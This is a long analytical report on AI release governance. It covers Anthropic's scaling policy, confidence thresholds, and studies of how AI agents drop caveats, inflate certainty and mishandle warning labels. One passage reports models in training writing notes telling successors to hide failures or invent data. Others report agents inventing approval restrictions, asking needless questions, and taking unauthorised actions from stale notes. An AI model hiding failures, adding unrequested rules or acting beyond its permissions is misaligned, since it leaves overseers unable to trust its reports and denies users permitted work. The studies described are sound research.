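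Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, no longer defines fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels. It recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that it has contained the relevant risk. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all its recommendations alone, but it does promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

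GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the February rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on. Anthropic's defence is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

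An argument is a better basis for a decision than a score nobody can interpret. But a company that judges the strength of its own argument after seeing the results has more freedom than a laboratory that must agree on its decision rule in advance. Anthropic could reduce this freedom by stating publicly before each round of tests which results would defeat its argument.

The thresholds are provisional too. Anthropic clarified its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and revised it in July, adding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model that greatly sped up research would not cross this part of the threshold if other factors slowed research enough to leave the overall pace of progress unchanged.

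### A threshold for confidence

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a general rule for such decisions:

Take action D if and only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Conf(D | E) is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the evidence E justifies the decision D. The threshold τ(D) is higher when mistakes are more serious, and the organisation must set it in advance. If confidence is below the threshold, the organisation can collect more evidence, defer the decision, add safeguards, or accept that it can't yet justify a decision.

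In one example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both find it 94% accurate. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it and monitors whether its performance changes. The other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the model, although their scores are identical. The rule therefore treats calibration status as part of the decision.

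The rule's main weakness is that it has no procedure for measuring confidence. Srivastava and Sah list existing methods, including Bayesian statistics and structured expert judgement, but leave the choice to each organisation, so two teams could read the same file and arrive at confidence scores of 0.6 and 0.9. They also leave open how to combine evidence about different risks, and acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework against the results of real decisions. Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to earlier confidence scores, which is a reason to expect problems with this one.

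Srivastava and Sah require confidence to be statistically calibrated, but they define it as a judgement about the evidence, not a probability about the world. This makes it hard to say which decisions were correct. A well-supported release can still go badly, and a company that wrongly holds back a safe chatbot may never find out. It could also take many years to tell 95% confidence from 90%, because in 20 decisions a company would expect one mistake at 95% and two at 90%.

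The threshold τ needs a calibration status too. If a wrong release is k times as bad as a wrong hold, the threshold that minimises expected loss is k / (k + 1), which is 75% for k = 3 and 95% for k = 19. If somebody guessed k, then τ is an assumed number, even when it appears in a formula beside a measured one.

The company can handle this the same way as the judge's error rates, by checking whether any plausible value changes the decision. At the release gate, the 70% chance of meeting the limit can stand in for confidence, and it is below the threshold for every k of 3 or more. The managers can therefore justify holding the chatbot without defending 95%, as long as they agree that a wrong release would be at least three times as bad as a wrong hold.

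## How AI agents lose caveats when they pass on findings

A manager can't delay a chatbot's release over an untested judge without knowing that the judge is untested. Suppose AI agents prepare the paperwork for the release decision. The first agent runs the test and writes: "The judge flagged 8 of 400 replies. It caught 13 of 16 known harmful outputs. Nobody has tested it for false alarms. The 3% limit is provisional." A second agent condenses this for the manager: "The harm rate is 2.0%, under the 3% limit." Both numbers are right, but the summary leaves out that the limit is provisional, that the judge missed 3 of 16 known harmful outputs, and that nobody has tested it for false alarms.

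Since 2025, several research groups have measured losses of this kind in hedges, privacy restrictions, permissions and the scope of scientific claims. None followed labels such as "assumed" or "provisional" through a governance decision, so applying their results to calibration status takes some inference. Most of the models they tested are small or no longer among the best.

### Wider and firmer claims

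A number's calibration status includes the use it was checked for, and a summary can widen that use without changing the number. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for shifts from a specific group to a whole category, from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. One trial found that a weekly diabetes drug, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

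Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. When simply asked for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B gave a broad conclusion for 89 of them, ChatGPT-4o for 65 and DeepSeek for 46. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference from the originals for GPT-3.5 Turbo or three Claude models. One of these, Claude 2, had 19 broad conclusions, about the same as the originals. Another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 40, almost as many as ChatGPT-4.5, which had 41 and did differ significantly. The p-value was 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the non-significant result doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided overgeneralising.

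A medical newsletter's expert summaries of 100 full articles were about as cautious as the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other doctors, so journalists might have been less cautious. Many of the broad claims kept a "may" or "suggests", so a summary can keep a hedge and still broaden the claim.

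In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured certainty directly. They gave five models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, and asked for paraphrases, newspaper versions or versions for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Even in plain paraphrases of the scientific sentences, the level of certainty changed in 38% to 64% of cases. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

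These percentages are rough, because people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. The 129 people who rated a sample agreed only weakly with one another, though the judge model matched their average better than a typical rater did.

Larger models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the newspaper versions, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, but about two thirds of its changes made the claim weaker. Weakening a claim also misstates a number's status, because wording like "may suggest" makes a validated figure look provisional.

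### What a word limit removes

Agents often pass on work in short summaries, and the next agent can't see what the summary left out. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 scenarios about these handoffs, in areas such as scheduling, customer support and medical administration. Each contains facts the next agent needs and two "boundary markers", phrases that limit how that agent should use or trust the information. A judge model gave a marker 1 point if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it dropped it.

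The paper's abstract reports that marker survival fell from about 0.80 in free summaries to about 0.57 under a 25-word limit. DeepSeek-R1-32B came closest to those figures, falling from 0.78 to 0.58, while GPT-5-mini fell from 0.98 to 0.69 and Qwen3-32B from 0.94 to 0.56. Under the same limit, the needed facts scored at least 0.97 for all three models. A flagship model did no better at keeping the markers, scoring 0.53.

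The results by type of marker are more relevant to calibration status. "No strict limit" is the average over five kinds of handoff:

| Marker | Number | GPT-5-mini, no strict limit | GPT-5-mini, 25 words | DeepSeek, no strict limit | DeepSeek, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be told | 24 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| What not to disclose | 24 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hedges, such as "not confirmed" | 14 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
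| Ownership, such as "Alex told me this privately" | 10 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Hedges and ownership claims fared worst. They are also the closest to calibration status, since hedges express doubt and ownership claims identify a source. But the exact scores are uncertain because there were only 14 hedges and 10 ownership claims.

Agents can drop caveats even when the length limit is generous. The original transcripts averaged 29 words, and DeepSeek's free summaries were about 1.6 times as long but still dropped 11% of the markers. Wang and colleagues also tested 493 records from another team's privacy dataset, where marker survival was 0.47 in free summaries and 0.28 in short ones, while the facts scored at least 0.95.

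Wang and colleagues measured harm as leaks of private information. When they passed on a sensitive fact without its marker, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in all 48 tests and DeepSeek in 37. With an explicit marker, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 2 tests and DeepSeek in 1. They didn't test whether an agent made a worse decision if it never saw a caveat such as "not confirmed". It is reasonable to expect worse decisions at a release gate, where the caveat "never tested for false alarms" should change the result, but these experiments don't show that effect.

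### Repeated handoffs

Losses can build up when a finding passes through several agents. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the originals after one round, and 40% after five. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round. Wang and colleagues tested three-step chains. When later agents recalled only part of the previous text, marker survival fell by a further 0.28 to 0.38 between the first and third handoffs. When they received all of it, the further loss was small enough to be due to chance.

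Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five agents. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset whose labels showed that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although nobody verified anything. In a second version, the agents also received and returned fields for the claim's support status, source, evidence and history. Another model then checked whether each output still meant the same as the original claim:

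| Chain | Status fields | Same meaning after agent 1 | Same meaning after agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model throughout, average of five models | No | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| One model throughout, average of five models | Yes | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | No | 93.5% | 31.3% |
| Five different models | Yes | 100% | 95.7% |

The drop to 31.3% doesn't prove that mixing models is dangerous. In the mixed chain, 79% of the claims still had their original meaning after three agents, but 42% did after the fourth, Mistral 7B. Because the models always ran in the same order, Cao and Dou couldn't tell whether the cause was that model, its position or the earlier rewriting. All five models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters.

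The gain from the fields is large, but it may not come from the status label. Agents with fields had to return the claim in its own field, which may have discouraged them from rewriting it. Cao and Dou didn't test the fields separately. The agents without fields were never told that the claims were unsupported, so they had no caveat to pass on.

The agents also damaged the fields. Mistral returned the complete set intact in only 64.6% of its outputs. The fifth agent scored 99.9%, but the check compared each output only with the fields that agent had received, so the high score doesn't show that the original record survived the whole chain.

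### Notes that add authority

An agent can also give a claim more authority than its source had. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied agents that save conversations as notes. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that couldn't authorise its later use. A user's own statement and a stranger's report can both become the note "The user lives in Seattle", though only the first should let the agent update the user's profile. At a release gate, "the supplier says its judge catches 95% of harm" could similarly become "the judge catches 95% of harm".

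Across seven models and seven sets of memory instructions, the agents gave 18% of the unauthorised claims too much authority, kept 8% with the right authority and left out the other 74%. They therefore overstated the authority of about two thirds of the claims they stored. An agent can score well on such a test by storing few claims. GPT-5.5 overstated the authority of only 5% of the claims, but it stored only 11% and overstated nearly half of those.

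*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines the notes that an agent writes to itself when it runs out of room for its full history and must continue from the notes alone. Chu gave the agents artificial office and coding tasks with a list of permitted actions, so that a program could check what they did. In new tasks, Qwen3-8B's notes contained an unsupported restriction 1.2% of the time and an unsupported permission 0.1% of the time. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the two AI readers checked only the notes that a simple program had flagged. A human reader agreed with most of the errors they marked but also found others.

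Some of the false permissions had expired. In one task, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the agent's notes still listed the rename as approved. The agent renamed the folder in 2 of 4 runs from those notes, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral text. Across two sets of runs, removing such sentences cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu combined the sets only after seeing the results. In a later set, unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which could be chance.

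Removing invented restrictions had a less consistent effect. In the development tasks, it reduced needless requests for approval from 251 to 151 in 256 runs. In the main test, which Chu had planned in advance with new tasks, it reduced them only from 126 to 119 in 148 runs, which was not significant. Many of those agents had earlier asked to act on the wrong target, and removing the restriction gave them no information about the right one.

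Similar errors occur in large developers' systems. Chu cites an OpenAI report on models that, during training, wrote notes instructing their successors to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's notes and 0.27% of another's.

### Why qualifiers go first

One simple explanation is that caveats are often grammatically optional. "The judge caught 13 of 16 harmful outputs in a small check" is still a complete sentence without "in a small check", but not without "the judge" or "caught". People who ask for a summary also usually want the main facts, and readers are less likely to notice a missing qualifier than a missing name.

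This explanation is plausible, but researchers haven't established the cause. Wang and colleagues tested the related idea that models drop caveats because they treat them as background. When they changed the label on the same text from "context" to "instructions", marker survival rose or fell by at most 0.07. That counts against the idea, though changing a label is a weak way to change how much weight a model gives the text.

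Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs didn't fully explain the changes in certainty, and that a model's own beliefs about a claim hardly predicted them. They suggest that models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or that people who rated answers during training preferred confident ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest something similar about ratings, but neither team tested this.

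A caveat's style may also affect whether it survives. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, which made formal ones relatively more prominent. If the same holds elsewhere, an engineer's "I guess we should look at this again" is more likely to disappear than the word "provisional".

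### Instructions, templates and typed fields

The easiest remedy, telling the model to keep the caveats, works only partly. A general request for accuracy can make the problem worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. With DeepSeek, the number of broad conclusions in the medical summaries rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, though with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 31 to 24.

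More specific instructions work better. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the share of paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so average certainty looked right even though many individual sentences were still wrong. Zhan and colleagues marked the claims that agents had to store, and the agents gave 56% of the unauthorised ones too much authority. Telling the agents to preserve each claim's speaker, uncertainty and endorsement cut this to 10%.

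Chu reduced invented restrictions by replacing a vague sentence in the instructions for the whole task, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. In new tasks, the share of notes with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for required approvals about as often. A blanket warning that "some figures are provisional" may cause similar confusion, so naming the provisional figures is safer.

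Lowering a model's temperature setting doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

A fixed template gives the caveat a place of its own. Wang and colleagues compared several forms of handoff, and these are the marker survival scores:

| Form of handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B | Other team's records |
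|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free summary | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Free summary with instruction to keep markers | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Template with separate sections | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Typed fields that the model fills in | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The template did best on the other team's records, where the free summaries lost most. Typed fields, which accept only a certain kind of entry, did worse than the template everywhere. A model filling in a field still has to decide what to write, and it can leave out a caveat just as it can in a sentence.

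Ordinary code can avoid this by copying the field without a model rewriting it. Zhan and colleagues tested a design close to this one. A model picked the message that supported each note, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into an authority label, which the system stored with the note. Agents took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with them. They completed 139 legitimate tasks without labels and 140 with them. In a separate test with seven models, agents took the forbidden action 41% of the time when the note described its source only in words, and 3% of the time when it also had a correct label.

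The release gate could use the same method for calibration status. The summarising agent would write "The chatbot's {harm_rate} is under {limit}", and a program would fill in the placeholders from the evaluation team's record: "The chatbot's harm rate of 2.5% (assumed) is under the limit of 3% (provisional)." The labels wouldn't count towards the agent's word limit. The program could reject any summary that left out a required placeholder or contained a number the agent typed itself. The record could also include the subject and permitted use of each number, as in Xia and colleagues' tuple.

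None of these studies tested this arrangement with calibration labels. An agent can still add "comfortably" before "under", and there is no room in a short label to explain that the judge has been given only English replies. Code will also copy a label that is wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave agents a correct list of who could receive each fact, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 tests each. When 5% of the entries were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in 2 tests and DeepSeek in 3. When 30% were wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15. The evaluation team therefore needs to check the labels before any agent uses them.

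## Whether people and models act on a warning flag

A correct flag can reach the decision-maker and still change nothing, as happened with the warnings about Robodebt. Recent experiments with AI agents, and studies of people who work with scores and approval prompts, suggest that readers respond most reliably to a flag when they have something to check the doubtful number against.

### Stale records and the "unverified" tag

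Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied how doubtful remarks become firm records and how AI agents act on them. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short facts that an agent can look up later. Like the summaries that lose caveats, these facts can sound firmer than the original remarks. In Kwon's test sessions, somebody mentioned in passing that Alice had become an administrator, but nobody mentioned that she had since gone back to a lower clearance. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 access requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When a session included the correction, both products recorded it and the agent made no wrong grants.

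Those remarks were casual but not hedged. Kwon tested hedged remarks on a third product, Zep, with 12 invented people. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a statement of fact for 11 of them, but never did so with "probably".

Kwon tested warnings by giving five models a clearance record in three forms: as a plain statement, with a tag marking it as unverified, and with an instruction to distrust it. The models could grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person.

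| Model | Wrong grants, plain record | Wrong grants, "unverified" tag | Wrong grants, told to distrust | Correct records escalated, "unverified" tag | Correct records escalated, told to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
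| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tag had no effect on wrong grants by two of the models. It prevented most of the Claude models' wrong grants, but those models also escalated many requests they could have decided correctly. The instruction to distrust the record eliminated wrong grants only because the models stopped deciding. It required them to escalate any decision that depended on the record, and every decision did. A release gate that blocks every product with a provisional input would have the same flaw.

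Kwon then gave three of the models a second source, a staff directory with Alice's correct clearance. All three decided every request correctly and escalated none. Kwon reports that the directory also corrected the plain record, which had no warning, so the improvement came from the directory, not the flag.

These are small scenarios constructed by a single author, with models that are now well behind the frontier. The directory was also designed to be correct. A real directory might have copied the same stale record, and checking it would then only have added false confidence.

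### Wording and position

Some expressions of doubt work better than others. When Kwon hedged the false claim with "probably", "may" or "might", the five models wrongly granted at most 13% of requests on average. With "reportedly", four of the five granted 81%, the same share as when the claim was stated as fact. The stronger GPT-5.4 refused most requests based on hearsay, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

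Kwon's explanation is that models ignore a tag beside a confident statement but respond to doubt within the statement. The evidence is mixed. "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified" is a confident statement with a tag at the end, yet wordings of that kind led to wrong grants in at most 27% of cases on average.

The position of a warning matters too. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked eleven models to approve or refuse actions based on a claim marked "(UNVERIFIED)". Only five clearly responded to the marker, and it also made some models refuse harmless requests. In a further test, a summarising model almost always kept the wording of the caveat, but the models that read the summaries approved nearly half of the risky requests. They had approved almost none when the marker came directly before the claim. Hu suggests that the summaries weakened the caveat by moving it to the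 end, in phrases such as "Verification not available". An instruction to accept only verified claims helped some models, made one worse and led another to refuse legitimate requests.

For the release gate, this favours "2.5% (assumed)" over a footnote, and "assumed" over a softer phrase such as "reported by the evaluation team".

### Labels and current models

Newer models don't all respond to labels either. In November 2026, Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six models as a simulated office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports. The software labelled details from the user as trusted and details from outside documents as untrusted. Sometimes a request called for a real action, such as a payment, and the only relevant detail was untrusted:

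| Model | Times it used the untrusted detail |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 197 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 94 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 196 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 145 of 214 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 347 of 349 |

A company therefore has to test whether its own model acts on its own labels, and repeat the test when the model changes. But in all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted detail and used one of them, it used the trusted one. This was true even of Llama, which otherwise ignored the labels. As with Kwon's directory, the models did well when they had a better alternative.

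Flags also cause problems when nothing is wrong. In runs without any false information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed every request correctly without labels. With labels, it completed only 75% without involving the user, mostly because it kept asking questions. Of its 130 questions, 55 were about details the user had already given. The software had merged each answer with an older untrusted note and, following the weakest-input rule, given the result the lower label, so the model asked again. When Motwani had the software store the answer separately and label it trusted, Sonnet completed 86% of requests without involving the user and never asked for the same detail twice. The simulated user always knew the right answer, which real users may not.

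A program can sometimes resolve the doubt before a model sees it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small models stale notes that conflicted with current information. Adding metadata to the notes improved every model's accuracy, but resolving the conflict in advance brought all four close to perfect accuracy. If the evaluation team has replaced an old catch rate with a new one, the gate should receive only the new one.

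### How people respond to stated uncertainty

People notice uncertainty when a text states it clearly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.5 out of 7 with no caveat, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal caveat.

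Two other results are relevant to designing flags. Adding only the word "estimated" did not change how uncertain people thought the number was. Doubling or halving the range also made no significant difference, perhaps because readers had nothing to compare it with. A manager who reads "give or take 0.93 points" may have the same difficulty unless the 3% limit is next to it.

In this work, the numerical range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the figure, which is some reassurance for teams that worry about looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people.

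Fewer researchers have tested labels for the quality of the evidence, such as "assumed". Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. Compared with people who saw no label, those told the evidence was low quality trusted it somewhat less, and those told it was high quality responded the same way. Readers therefore seem to assume unlabelled evidence is good, which is a strong reason to label weak numbers. The low-quality label also made people rate eye protection as less effective, so labels can weaken support for a sensible precaution.

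These experiments measured opinions, and lower trust doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people accepted AI advice more often when it came with a high confidence score. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. People accepted hedged advice less often, but they didn't become more accurate either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

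*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy partly restored it. A release manager with a fluent AI summary may also be reluctant to answer "we can't tell yet", so the form should include that answer as a standard option.

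### Caseworkers and risk scores

The best record of professionals using uncertain numbers at work comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of the teams' discussions of 207 reports. For some of these reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Caseworkers were supposed to form a first opinion, then look at the score and take it into account.

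The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. One caseworker said of a 12: "I don't know what that means." The screen showed the predicted removal rate for each score, but the teams discussed only the score. The rate was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. When a score contradicted their view, the teams usually explained it away, for example by arguing that it gave too much weight to a family's history. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both after high scores, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall.

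The caseworkers weren't necessarily wrong, because the score left out everything in the current report. But they never questioned a score that agreed with them. Similarly, a manager who wants to ship might use the label "provisional" to dismiss a bad result but ignore the label on a good one.

The study tested risk scores rather than warning flags, in one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. But *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found that access to a score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors there received the score with the case records rather than after forming a first opinion, which may help explain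 the different result, though the tools and staff also differed. A company could easily show managers the flags before they take a position.

### Approval prompts and alert fatigue

Many AI agents ask a person to approve an action before they take it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 such requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from the full invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

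| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33 seconds |

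Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The additional gain from arranging it well could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had good reason to stay alert because half of all requests were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of them.

Frequent prompts also lead people to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which covers software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue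 or a need to keep moving rather than trust. A long list of approvals is therefore poor evidence that anyone reviewed the actions.

None of this establishes how many flags are too many, but arithmetic gives an idea. If a manager has forty checks with three untested inputs each, and each flag takes 33 seconds to read, reading all 120 flags takes 66 minutes. If only five of those inputs could plausibly change a decision, reading their flags takes under three minutes. The gate should show the manager those five flags and keep the rest in the record.

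### What an effective flag contains

"Some inputs are provisional" is a poor flag for the hypothetical release gate. A better one would be "This release is on hold. Nobody has tested how often the judge flags harmless replies. Read the 8 flagged replies here. If at least 4 are harmless, the chatbot meets the limit." From this, the manager can tell which input is doubtful, what to do about it, and which result would change the decision.

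The evidence is strongest for including a way to check. Kwon's directory and Motwani's trusted details improved the decisions even of models that ignored warnings. The case for naming the input and its consequence is weaker because it rests partly on the uncertain last step in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Instructions to the reader clearly change behaviour, but an instruction to distrust or escalate everything only causes delay. Keeping flags rare is sensible, though the evidence for it comes mainly from incident reports.

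### Blame and challenge

A flag can protect the people who write it more than the people it is supposed to help. If the evaluation team marks a number "provisional" and the manager signs anyway, the team can later point to the warning, even if the manager had no time or means to act on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agent systems weaken the human judgement they rely on for oversight. On that view, giving an overloaded reviewer another warning only makes the process look safer.

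The opposing view is that people cannot challenge a doubt they do not know about. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* gives communicators five rules, including disclosing uncertainties and stating the quality of the evidence, so that the audience can judge how far to trust it. A warning that fails at first can still be useful later. The officials' legal warning about Robodebt, for example, helped the royal commission establish what the minister had known.

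Both views can be right about the same flag. An auditor with access to the test data can use the label "assumed" to find the weak point in an hour, while a manager with a launch that afternoon can only accept the risk or refuse it. The flag should stay, because removing it would make the weak point harder for the auditor to find without reducing the manager's risk. But the evaluation team should be responsible for resolving it, since they can run the test, and the manager needs the authority to wait for the result.

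A company can also test whether its reviewers act on flags. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal, and describes giving reviewers proposals with serious errors while blocking the proposed actions before they can do harm. At the release gate, the company could occasionally submit a record whose flag shows that the judge misses half the harm. If managers approve most of these records, the company should stop counting their signatures as a safeguard.

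## Keeping a flag current: registers, expiry dates and legal duties

Managers have good reason to ignore flags that are often out of date. A flag stays current only if someone is responsible for the number behind it and something prompts them to recheck it. Almost no laws require this yet.

### A parameter register

A parameter register lists the numbers that a company's decisions depend on. Three entries for the release gate might look like this:

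| Field | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Release limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0% | 80%, standard error 10 points | 3% |
| Owner | Evaluation lead | Evaluation lead | Policy lead |
| Evidence | None | 13 of 16 harmful outputs caught | Borrowed from an older product |
| Permitted use | Choosing replies for a person to read | The same, and releases with a guard band | This chatbot only |
| Status | Assumed | Provisional | Provisional |
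| Review date | Before the next release | 1 March, or when the judge changes | 1 March |
| Dependent decisions | This chatbot's release; two other teams' use of the judge or the 2.0% | The same | This chatbot's release |
| Needed for "validated" | 1,000 labelled harmless replies | 300 labelled harmful replies | A study of harm from products just under the limit |
| Who may promote it | A reviewer outside the evaluation team | The same | The risk committee |

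The release script should read the value and status from the register each time it runs. If an engineer types a 3 into the script instead, the script's decisions won't change when the policy lead revises the register.

The evaluation lead shouldn't promote their own numbers, especially in the week of a launch. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to have models challenged by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. A junior analyst from another team might have the expertise and independence but not the standing. Demoting a number should be easier than promoting it, because a needless retest usually does less harm than a bad number that everyone trusts.

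### Changing a value or a status

A register also needs rules about how far its owners can change a number. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks actions proposed by AI agents in hospitals, such as sending a patient's file to a nursing facility. The software separates fixed rules from adjustable parameters. One fixed rule is that unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval. Confidence cut-offs are adjustable, but only within a declared range and with the approval of a safety and operations board. The software rejects any value outside the range.

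If the invented company declared a range of 1% to 3% for its release limit, nobody could raise the limit to 5% the night before a launch. Whoever chooses the range would still need evidence for it.

To set a cut-off, a hospital starts with a cautious default, 0.9 in the paper's example, and runs the system in "shadow mode", where it records its verdicts but takes no action. After a few hundred cases, clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample that includes extra cases from near the cut-off. The owner then picks a value and writes down why. Wu and colleagues give a good example of labelling one's own constant when they describe "a few hundred" as a working minimum that nobody has validated as a general sample size.

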